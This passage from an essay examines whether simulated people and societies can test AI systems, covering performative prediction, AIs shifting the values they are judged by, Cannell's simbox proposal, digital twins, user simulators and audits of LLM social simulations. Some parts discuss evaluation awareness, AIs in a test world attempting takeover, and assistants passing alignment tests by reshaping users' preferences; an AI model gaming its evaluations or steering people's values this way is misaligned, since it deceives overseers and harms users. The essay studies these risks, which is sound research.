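Lucas's firms respond to a policy, but people also respond to predictions about themselves. If a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts.

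In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population with one that depends on the model:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z ~ D(θ)

Here θ is the model's settings, and Z is the data on one person, such as their income and whether they repaid a loan. D(θ) is what the population becomes once the model is in use. The loss, ℓ, is the penalty for an error, and E means the average. So the performative risk, PR, is the model's average penalty on the people it has helped to change.

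Nobody usually knows D(θ) in advance. It is exactly what a model of society would have to supply. Without one, developers can deploy a model, collect new data, refit the model to the data and deploy it again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The first quantity, ε, is how far the population shifts for each unit of change in the model. The second, γ, is how sharply the penalty curves upwards around the best setting. The third, β, is how quickly the slope of the penalty can change as the model or the data change. Roughly, retraining settles if people react weakly enough compared with how sharply the penalty curves. If they react too strongly, it may never settle. In one example from the paper, any prediction of at least one half makes the outcome 0, and any lower prediction makes it 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, like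 drivers who all leave a busy road for an empty one and fill it.

Large neural networks generally don't meet these conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the framework so that people respond to a network's predictions instead of its internal settings, and again uses repeated retraining to look for a stable model.

But stability is a weak kind of success, because a model's predictions may match the data because the model has changed the data. Großmann gives the example of predictive policing, which Ensign and colleagues studied in 2018. Police sent to an area record more crime there, so the model sends more police. This can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data but whose predictions no efficient test can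 distinguish from the true outcomes.

A model can reduce its errors by making people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the model predicts a 50% chance of heads, and this rises steadily with the prediction, reaching 80% if the model is certain of heads. A prediction of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A prediction of 83% is too high, because the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower. A more biased coin is easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

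Großmann applies the same idea to human values. In performative target shift, an AI changes the human values it is later judged against. For example, people who deal with AI systems every day may gradually come to accept AIs acting on their own.

To see what this does to a test, imagine an assistant that makes small decisions for people, such as which emails to answer and what to buy. Let a be the number of decisions it makes for each person in a week, and v the number that people would ideally like it to make. Suppose that

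v = 10 + 0.5a

People who have no assistant would like to hand over 10 decisions. A developer learns this from a survey and builds an assistant that makes exactly 10. Once people are used to it, they want it to make 15. The developer measures the gap, refits the assistant to make 15, and measures again.

| Round | Decisions the AI makes (a) | Decisions people then want it to make (v) | Measured gap |
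|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If the developer's pass mark is a gap of less than 2, the assistant passes in round three, and the gap shrinks in every later round. But the assistant gets worse by the standard people held before they had it. It starts by making exactly as many decisions as they wanted and ends up making twice as many.

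Perdomo and colleagues' condition holds here. Each extra decision by the AI raises the ideal by half a decision, so ε is 0.5, which is below γ/β, since that ratio is 1 if the penalty is the squared gap. An assistant that makes 20 decisions has zero performative risk, so it is also the best possible one by their measure. That measure counts errors but doesn't account for where people end up. If each extra decision raised the ideal by 1.2 instead, people would always want more than they had, and the gap would grow from 12 to 14.4 and keep growing. The test would then catch the problem, which it misses when the influence is moderate.

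It isn't obvious from the table that anything has gone wrong. People may have found out that they had never enjoyed choosing washing powder, or they may have lost the habit of deciding things and no longer trust themselves to do it. The numbers would be the same in either case, even in a perfect copy of society, so more realism would not tell the developer whether to judge the assistant by the ideal of 10 or the ideal of 20. It would help the developer find out before release that the influence is 0.5 and not 0.05.

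*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a way to choose. It argues that once interaction with AI forms people's preferences, alignment requires more than satisfying them, and it proposes constraining AI systems by people's preferences about how their own preferences change. For example, a developer could ask people before launch whether they would mind coming to rely on an assistant for 20 decisions a week. Their answers might also change with use, but the developer would have a record of the original ones.

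In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study target shift with a very unrealistic model of society. The model represents a person's values as one point in space and a personal assistant's estimate of those values as another. A third point represents the surroundings, meaning the values that would serve the person best under present conditions. This point keeps moving, and the person's values drift towards it. The assistant updates its estimate from the person's past values, and acting on that estimate pulls the person back towards those past values.

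If the surroundings move steadily at speed d, two distances eventually settle:

gap between person and assistant = d/r

person's lag behind the surroundings = d(k + r)/(rw)

Here r is how quickly the assistant updates its picture, w is how quickly the person learns from the surroundings, and k is how strongly the assistant pulls. The gap doesn't depend on k, so it stays at 0.02 with the default settings of Tomašev and colleagues (r = 0.1, w = 0.05 and d = 0.002). With the same settings, the person's lag is 0.04 with no pull, 0.08 with a pull of 0.1 and 0.24 with a pull of 0.5. A developer who measured only how well assistants matched their users couldn't tell an assistant with no influence from one that left its user six times as far behind.

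Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with assistants. After a sudden, extreme change in the surroundings, people whose assistants influenced them weakly recovered quickly, while those whose assistants influenced them strongly stayed badly adapted. The strongly influenced people kept using their assistants heavily because they and their assistants still agreed.

Calling this a harm assumes that some set of values suits the times best. A person who resists a bad trend would count as maladapted in this model, yet the paper acknowledges that such resistance is sometimes a moral necessity. The model also can't show how strongly real assistants influence people, though there is evidence that they do. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for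 at least two months, a change most people would probably welcome.

Still, three moving points were enough to expose a flaw in an obvious test. That counts against premise 2 if the premise means that only a realistic society can teach developers about effects on society. The premise is much stronger as a claim about the size of those effects, because finding out how far a particular assistant will move people requires measuring people or having a very good model of them.

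### Testing in a world unlike ours

In the essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues for testing AIs in a deliberately unrealistic world. A simbox, or simulation sandbox, is a closed virtual world whose AI inhabitants grew up in it and know nothing of the real one. It might resemble a medieval village or a fantasy game. It contains no computers, so its inhabitants have little reason to suspect that they live in a simulation. Researchers would watch how these AIs treat each other, keep the designs that produce altruistic agents, and change the others. "LOVE" stands for learning others' values or empowerment, where empowerment roughly means the ability to shape one's own future.

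This is more plausible than it may sound. Cannell wants to test a general design, meaning an AI's structure and the way it learns, before anyone uses it to build an AI for the real world. Someone who learned to care about other people in a village will usually go on caring about them in a city, even if the village had nothing like an underground railway or a bank. If a design produced considerate agents in hundreds of very different worlds, it would be fairly surprising if it failed to do so in ours. Kalai's proposal to test a training process in many simulated worlds relies on a similar hope.

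The agents' ignorance makes the test more informative as well as safer. An AI that has never heard of testing can't behave well just because it recognises a test. Yudkowsky and Soares say that safe tests don't offer a real chance to seize power, but this AI can believe it has one. If it takes over the village, researchers can study what went wrong and start again. Its behaviour may still not carry over to a far more capable AI.

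By the standard of adequacy for purpose, a fantasy village could be a good model. The test is meant to show whether a design produces agents that help others when they could gain by harming them. A world that tests this must contain temptations and agents with needs of their own, but it doesn't obviously have to contain job websites.

But this tests alignment in the disposition sense and provides very little evidence about alignment in the consequence sense. Cannell's proposal avoids premise 2 by testing something that never required a realistic society.

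### Building something closer to a real city

*CERN for AGI* (Bojić, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *CERN for AI*, proposes a more realistic test world, a virtual city in which language models play "digital citizens" who talk, make decisions and form social structures. Researchers would put an advanced AI into the city, watch how it behaves among the citizens and correct it before it reaches real people. AI Town, a similar early project, is a small virtual town whose AI residents chat with each other and with visitors.

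The paper is a theoretical framework for such a city. Bojić and colleagues chose 10 theories and methods from more than 200 in fields including sociology, psychology, economics and physics. For instance, they would use the Big Five, a standard description of personality, to give citizens different characters, and game theory to study how an AI makes decisions. They chose theories for their relevance to advanced AI, their ethical content and how easily programmers could combine them with existing techniques. These are sensible reasons to include a theory, but they are not evidence that a city built from all 10 would behave like a real one. Bojić and colleagues name the unpredictability of real social life as one of the main limitations.

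Computing power is the most obvious obstacle. If a million citizens each needed a hundred replies a day from a language model, one simulated year would take 36.5 billion replies, and researchers would have to repeat it many times to see how much the results varied. A simbox has fewer inhabitants but may need more computing power for each one, since a capable AI would have to learn everything from scratch inside it. This obstacle will probably fade sooner than the others, because computing gets cheaper and many questions don't need a million citizens. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using simple mathematical models first, to find the situations that justify a computationally intensive simulation.

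Realism also conflicts with containment. The simbox is safe because its inhabitants know nothing about computers, companies or the internet, but an AI affects society largely through these. An AI would learn a great deal about our world from a test world detailed enough to show what happens to a job market. It is therefore hard to see how a developer could make the test world resemble ours and still keep the AI from knowing it is in a test.

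Today's language models already know about AI safety tests and simulated worlds, because the human writing they learn from discusses both. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who gave models extra training on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can improve a score. A developer could train a new AI without human text and raise it in a simbox, but it would be very different from the AIs people use. The developer would have to assume that a design that worked without human text would work the same way with it.

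The last difficulty is that the simulated society has to contain the AI under test. The developer can copy the AI exactly, unlike the other inhabitants, and the copy will write the same sort of letters in the simulation as outside it. But every simulated user needs a working copy, so simulating a billion conversations takes at least as much computation as having them. Society will also keep changing around the AI. Rival companies will release their own systems in response, and the developer will replace this one within months, perhaps with a version trained on what its users did.

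If the simulated people also run on language models, a model playing an employer may find a cover letter convincing for the same reasons that another model wrote it that way. The two models have learned from much of the same text and may share blind spots that no human employer has. Employers in the simulated job market could then keep trusting cover letters long after real employers had stopped.

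## How closely simulated people match real people

Premise 3 claims that no model of society is faithful enough to stand in for the real one. Individuals are the easiest place to start examining this claim, because researchers can compare a simulated person with a real one. If a language model plays an employer in a simulated job market, for example, they can show the same letters to a real employer and compare the responses. Two kinds of simulated person are common. A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and is meant to answer as that person would. A user simulator is a language model that plays a customer, usually an invented one, while somebody tests another AI system.

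### How researchers make and score a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made simulated twins of 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They rebuilt the twins with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, for the paper's November 2026 version.

An AI interviewer first spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues, asking follow-up questions based on their answers. Participants then completed a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could see how often people gave the same answers.

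To make a twin, the researchers gave the model a person's interview, survey answers or both, and told it to imitate that person. They always held back the answer the twin had to predict. A twin's survey score is the share of 150 questions on which it picked the same answer as the person.

| Method | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always picking the most common answer | 59.3% |
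| Twin with basic demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model with both | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and politics predicted that person's answers hardly better than guessing the most common answer. Interview and survey answers helped much more. Twins given both covered two thirds of the distance between that baseline and a rough upper limit set by how consistent people were in their own answers. They did somewhat worse, at 68.3%, on 415 people who gave an interview but didn't complete the second round, so the main figure may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

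The fine-tuned model did best because the examples chosen for its further training included other participants' answers to the same questions. An ordinary statistical program with the same advantage, using survey answers and no language model, scored 72.6%. A developer can't train a model this way to predict how people will react to an AI that nobody has used, because there are no reactions to train on.

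Richer information did not help with the economic games either. In the trust game, for example, a player sends money to a second player, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to give back. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the twins' choices were from the people's. Twins with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average and twins with only demographics by 0.27, a difference that could easily be chance. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have been off by 0.28, and people repeating the games were off by 0.21. A two-hour interview about someone's life apparently does little to help a language model predict how that person will play these games. Premise 1 is largely about what people do, so this is a more serious failure than a few missed survey questions.

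The twins also overreacted in the five experiments that compared responses to different versions of a situation. The typical effect on twins was 4.9 times the effect on people. In the four experiments that had a clear effect on people, the effect on twins was in the same direction, and the fifth had no clear effect on either group. Five experiments are too few to generalise from, but if the pattern holds, a developer could use twins to predict the direction of a change's effect on people and still badly misjudge its size.

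### Where the 85% came from

This research is better known for another figure, from the first version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which reported that the twins reproduced people's survey answers "85% as accurately" as the people themselves did two weeks later. Some coverage left out the comparison with people's own consistency. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the twins predicted responses "with 85% accuracy".

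The twins in that version actually gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. People repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85. Dividing is reasonable because a twin can't be expected to match an answer that the person changes within two weeks. However, even always picking the most common answer scores high on the resulting scale. With the 2026 figures, it would score 75% (59.3 divided by 79.5), compared with 92% for the twins with interviews and surveys.

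The two versions also used different questions. The first was scored on 177, and Park and colleagues later removed 27 that overlapped with interview questions. On the remaining 150, the original twins, which ran on the older GPT-4o, matched people 65.6% of the time. Twins running on Claude Opus 5.5 with the same interviews matched people 69.4% of the time.

The new version corrects a larger error in the analysis of the experiments. The first version gave a correlation of 0.98 between effect sizes in the twins and in people, which would mean the twins almost perfectly predicted which experiments had large effects. The corrected figure for those twins is 0.68. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The new paper is nevertheless more cautious than the first, and states that its findings don't establish that simulated people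 can replace real ones in research.

### Close to everyone, but poor at telling people apart

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable verdict in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. They preregistered the studies, recording the outcomes and the main analysis in advance.

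Their accuracy score measures closeness, so a near miss earns most of the marks:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin and person) / (length of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. Twins given five hundred of a person's answers averaged 0.748 across the studies. That was 0.014 higher than the same language model scored with no information about the person (0.734), while random answers scored 0.629. Twins given only demographic information scored 0.746, which was statistically indistinguishable from the full version.

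For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. This shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. The correlation averaged 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

An accuracy of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.20 are compatible because they measure different things. For example, suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and their twins can be made in two ways.

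| | Person's answer | Twin, method 1 | Twin, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Person B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Person C | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Person D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

With method 1, each twin's answer is off by only one point, but the answers don't show who feels more strongly than whom. Method 2 ranks the four people correctly, even though each twin's answer is two points too low. Real people often give middling answers, so a model with no information about them can score well on accuracy by doing the same.

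A developer needs the correlation to be high to know which users would come to rely too heavily on an assistant, but not to know the public's average reaction. The twins' averages weren't very good either. On a typical outcome, their average differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues estimate is about as much error as a researcher would get from asking ten people.

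Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, up to 0.86 for personality, but they measured something different. They compared the pattern of each person's scores on five personality traits with the pattern of the twin's five scores, then averaged over people. A twin can do well on this measure by reflecting what people in general are like. For instance, most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin can get that part of the pattern right without knowing anything about the individual. Twins given only demographic information reached 0.73.

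The supplement to the same paper includes correlations across people, which are closer to what Peng and colleagues measured. On this measure, the figures for twins with the interview drop from 0.83 to 0.56 for personality and from 0.48 to 0.11 for the economic games.

Even 0.56 is well above 0.20. The most likely reason is that Park and colleagues tested their twins on established questionnaires about subjects close to what participants had already discussed, whereas Peng and colleagues used many new questions on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms. The newer model may also have helped, although Peng and colleagues got no better results when they replaced GPT-4.1 with several alternatives, including Gemini 3 Pro. Their study is probably the better guide for testing a new AI, because established questionnaires don't cover the public's reaction to something new.

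### Too rational and too agreeable

Random errors would partly cancel out in a large simulated population. Many of the twins' errors lean the same way, so they don't.

Simulated people tend to be too clever. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins usually knew the right answer to factual questions that many people got wrong. They also failed to show some well-known quirks of human choice, such as the compromise effect, in which people favour an option more once a more extreme one appears beside it. They did show a strong default effect, the habit of sticking with whatever option is already selected, in a classic experiment that researchers have written about for years, but not in a new experiment designed to produce the same effect. The twins seem to have reproduced a published finding rather than a human habit. Zhao and colleagues warn of this problem when they say that a simulation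 can contain a pattern without its cause.

The economic games fit this description less well. Park and colleagues call the twins hyper-rational in these games because, on average, the twins' choices were closer than people's to the ones that would earn a player the most. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, where keeping the money pays best, twins based on interviews and surveys gave 56% of their money and people gave 74%. But in the trust game, where sending everything would have earned the most, the twins sent 52% and people sent 68%. With no information about the player, the model gave or sent 50% in both games. The twins may simply have stayed close to that default, which looks selfish in the first game and timid in the second.

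The second tendency is to be too agreeable. Twins were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. They were also more comfortable with technology. Peng and colleagues found them more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants and less bothered by targeted advertising. A simulated public with these opinions could approve of an AI system that the real public would dislike.

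Finally, twins are too consistent. When Park and colleagues ran the same twins twice, the twins gave the same survey answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the people. The twins' opinions also followed their political ideology more closely than people's opinions do, so fewer conservative twins held a surprising liberal view.

### Simulated customers

AI companies and researchers rely on user simulators to test conversational agents. τ-bench, a standard set of such tests, covers customer service for an airline and a shop. The simulator receives written instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and writes the customer's messages. The agent replies and uses software tools to look up and change bookings. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state.

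Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators that dealt with the same agent. Each simulator got a score from 0 to 100, the average of six parts. Four parts concern the customer's behaviour, one the agent's success rate and one the customer's ratings of the agent. For each measure of behaviour, with a rate of M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

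100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. This gives a score of 48, where 100 means the rates are identical.

The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while people scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of participants with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Four models specially trained to imitate users or other people scored between 47 and 67.

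Simulated customers made the agent's job easier than human customers did. People often wrote very short messages and left out details, while simulators tended to supply names, order numbers and dates at once. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, and simulators were more likely to politely suggest another approach. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

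Simulators also generally rated the agent more highly than people did. GPT-5.1 gave it much higher marks for seeming human and for whether the customer would use it again, but slightly lower marks for completing the task. People said 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check were successful, and about a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The agent's "real" success rate therefore depends partly on a definition of success that customers don't share.

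Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator more realistic by prompting it with a description of how real customers behave. On 50 tasks, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small trial with one model, and a better prompt might work.

### Whose behaviour the simulators match

A simulator may resemble some customers more than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Simulation* with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using shop tasks from τ-bench and GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on whether the agent succeeded zero, one, two, three, four or five times in five attempts with a simulated customer. This selection set the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at 50%.

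The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, which seems fairly close to the simulated rate, but that average combines two groups with different results. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% for the white speakers and 33.4% for the Black speakers, although only 22 people were in the latter group.

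Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also measured how far apart simulated and human success rates were at each level of difficulty. For this age group, the average gap was 13.0 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

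The results also suggest that simulators don't always overstate an agent's success. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed all five attempts with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with 39.0% of Americans. Chance probably explains part of this, because a task that the agent fails five times in a row isn't necessarily impossible and will often look easier in the next five attempts. Still, a developer can't correct for the simulators by subtracting the same number of points from every score. The choice of simulator matters too, since changing only the model that played the customer raised the same agent's success rate on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

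Simulators also mislead developers about what needs fixing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They judged that the agent alone was responsible for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. With people, the usual cause was something the customer did, such as misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. An agent that serves the public has to cope with such behavior, and a developer who relies on simulated customers will see too little of it.

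### An alignment test with a simulated public

Tests of conduct can work well with unrealistic users, because an assistant that invents a refund policy has broken the rules whether or not the customer is real. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since the assistant may never have faced the impatience or confusion that would make it behave badly. Developers can partly solve this by simulating users who are vague, hostile or upset. These users don't need to be as common in the test as they are in real life, because the aim is to find situations where the assistant fails. Developers can also reuse real users' messages from past conversations.

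To predict how many people will do something, a simulation needs to get the proportions of different behaviours right. Suppose a government wants to know how many more appeals its benefits office will receive if claimants get an AI assistant to write them. The simulated claimants would probably have every reference number ready and keep going until the form was complete. Some real claimants would lose the letter, misread a question or give up, so the forecast would be too high. Simulating a million claimants instead of a thousand would make the forecast more precise but no more accurate, because they would all be unrealistically patient.

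A simulated public is even less suitable for judging whether an AI has left people as they would want to be. Twins that accept hiring algorithms more readily than the people they copy, or simulated customers who would happily use the agent again, will tend to judge an AI too favourably. An overall approval rate could also be about right and still hide a group that the system serves badly, as the American average did with dialect.

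Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the same agent still performs best. This is a good approach for customer service, where a few hundred people can try the agent and report what happened. It helps less with the cover letters, because any employer in 2022 could have judged whether a particular letter was persuasive, but none had yet spent months receiving well-tailored letters from every applicant.

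## How closely simulated societies match real societies

Simulating each person accurately would not be enough to refute premise 3, because what happens in a job market also depends on who meets whom, what they remember and how they react to each other. Agents can mistake each other's errors for evidence.

### How a simulated society runs

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models existed. In the early 1970s, Thomas Schelling built famous models of how neighbourhoods become segregated. These were agent-based models, in which many simple characters follow a programmer's rules. Newer simulations replace most of the rules with a language model, which takes a description of a character's situation and generates the character's next action.

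Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a typical LLM social simulation to study online echo chambers in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Each of its 100 agents has a written profile and a fixed opinion, from −2 to 2, on whether advanced AI should be regulated more strongly. In each of 15 rounds, the program picks some agents at random to take a turn. Each chosen agent sees up to five recent posts from its neighbours in a fixed social network, and can then write a post, repost, reply or do nothing. Its choice changes what its neighbours see later. A language model doesn't remember earlier turns by itself, so the program stores them and shows each agent the last two rounds.

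Ye and colleagues use the record of the whole group to count who replied to or reposted whom, then calculate how far agents interacted mainly with others who shared their opinion. More elaborate simulations also give agents diaries, plans, money and places to go.

### The case for using them

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulated people are cheap and that researchers could use them to study things they can't try on real people, such as a large change in government policy. The strongest evidence they cite is a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. After adjusting for measurement error, the correlation with the real effects was 0.91 for GPT-4's predictions and 0.84 for predictions by members of the public.

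That is a good result, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't report how GPT-4 did on the experiments that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful. The study also provides little evidence about groups, because survey participants answer alone.

Anthis and colleagues name five obstacles to simulating people accurately, and consider all of them tractable. Simulated people vary too little, misrepresent some groups and give overly agreeable answers. They may also reach humanlike answers through processes unlike human thinking, and they may be inaccurate in conditions unlike those already studied.

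In one simple game, language models' choices varied less than people's. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra points. People chose a wide range of numbers, with a median of 17, while language models almost always chose 19 or 20. A simulated market made up of such players would lack much of the disagreement that makes people trade.

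For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies, which help researchers plan an experiment on people, and for exploratory studies, which suggest ideas to test later. Mistakes do fairly little harm in both. They hope that simulations will eventually replace human participants in complete studies. They count large policy experiments among the most difficult uses, and predicting how a new AI will affect society is similarly difficult.

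The best evidence against premise 3 would be a simulated group whose behavior correctly predicted a real group's behavior, with the prediction made before anyone knew the outcome. No published study seems to report one, although the field is large enough that a case could have gone unnoticed. Anthis and colleagues had not yet seen anyone preregister a simulation's predictions, even about individuals, and they encouraged researchers to do so.

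Simulated societies are hard to validate partly because the simulations that are easiest to check are the least informative. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) separates replications, which test whether a language model reproduces a known effect, from simulations of new phenomena, which often have no human data to compare with. Researchers can check a replication against the known effect, but the model may have read about that effect during training, a problem that simulations of new phenomena avoid.

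### Why looking believable isn't enough

Researchers who lack human data often ask whether a simulation looks right. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that many studies relied entirely on subjective judgements of believability, and that even the most rigorous didn't adequately show that their simulations were accurate enough for their purpose. The review later appeared in a journal as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

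A reader can tell from the dialogue whether a simulated quarrel between two neighbours sounds natural, but not whether such quarrels should happen twice a week or twice a year. How the neighbourhood changes over time may depend on that frequency.

The agents in older agent-based models were so obviously simplified that researchers had to defend every rule governing their behaviour, and critics complained that the rules reflected the modeller's intuitions. A model with enough adjustable parameters could fit nearly any data. Other researchers could almost never replicate the results, and some findings turned out to come from software bugs.

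Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make these problems worse. Nobody can say exactly why a model gave a particular answer, and it may answer differently the next time. It may also replay events from its training data, as Zhao and colleagues warn. A simulated bank run could then look convincing without showing whether a new kind of bank would suffer one.

### An audit of 576 simulations

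*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) describes in more detail how researchers design these simulations. Its September 2026 version checks 576 studies, from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026, against six criteria whose initials spell PIMMUR.

| Criterion | What it requires | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, role or something similar | 85.4% |
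| Interaction | Agents react to each other, and not just to statistics from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Language models can't work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data on people, and not only with a theory | 36.1% |

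These percentages leave out studies that didn't report enough for the auditors to decide. Overall, 91.1% of studies failed at least one criterion and 2.4%, or 14 studies, met all six.

The first of those figures probably makes the field look worse than it is, since a study can fail a criterion and still be useful for exploring ideas. Some of the judgements are also unreliable. Six language models judged whether each study's instructions steered the agents, and their verdicts differed widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73% of the studies, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28%. The models also tended to flag studies that gave agents personality traits, which human experts consider a normal part of a profile.

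It is harder to dismiss the finding that nearly two thirds of the studies with enough information to judge had no comparison with human data. The auditors found no such comparison for any of ten open-ended societies, in which agents live together without a set task. These simulations most resemble the test world that premise 2 seems to require.

To check for awareness, the auditors showed six recent models the instructions from each study and asked them to infer its purpose. The models got it right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for earlier models in a pilot covering 39 papers. The auditors conclude that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. They may well be right, but the pilot also used a different set of papers, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

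An agent that recognises a famous experiment may act out the published result. A new simulation of a new AI would have no published result to act out, but the agents might still guess what the researchers hoped to find. Safety tests face a similar problem, called evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested.

### Two friends who hate each other

The auditors also repeated five experiments whose designs had failed some of the criteria. One tested social balance, a theory that the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 and others later extended. In the theory, relationships among three people are balanced if all three are friends, all three are enemies, or two are friends with a common enemy. The only other arrangement, in which one person has two friends who hate each other, is considered unstable because the person in the middle feels pressure to take a side.

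In the original simulation (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024), agents read a description of who liked whom and then decided whether to change their opinions of each other. All six of the auditors' models recognised Heider's theory as the basis of these instructions. When the auditors ran the experiment, agents often mentioned the theory in their reasoning before deciding whom to like.

The auditors then gave the agents different backgrounds and removed the description of relationships. Three agents talked as a group, and each had to work out from the conversation who got on with whom. The share of balanced relationships fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. An agent with two friends who were enemies would typically remark on the problem and stay friends with both. Making the agents talk had almost no effect by itself. The drop came when the auditors also varied the agents' backgrounds and hid the purpose of the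 experiment.

This is good evidence that the original result depended on the instructions. It doesn't show that the second version is closer to human behaviour, because the auditors didn't run either version with people. Staying friends with two people who are enemies of each other may be what most people would do, or it may reflect the excessive agreeableness of language models. The original figure was also less impressive than it sounds, because five of the eight possible combinations (62.5%) would be balanced if a coin toss decided whether each pair were friends or enemies.

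The other four experiments had mixed results. In a simulation of fake news, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33% when the auditors removed an instruction to show confirmation bias. Agents followed the crowd less when they had to learn other agents' opinions through discussion instead of reading a tally. In a game of telephone, the message changed faster when agents were no longer told to repeat it accurately. But a simulated friendship network produced a few very popular members both before and after the auditors redesigned it. The auditors had picked five studies that broke their rules and had public code, so these results don't show how many of the other 571 would give similar results after such changes.

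### The effect of a bullet list

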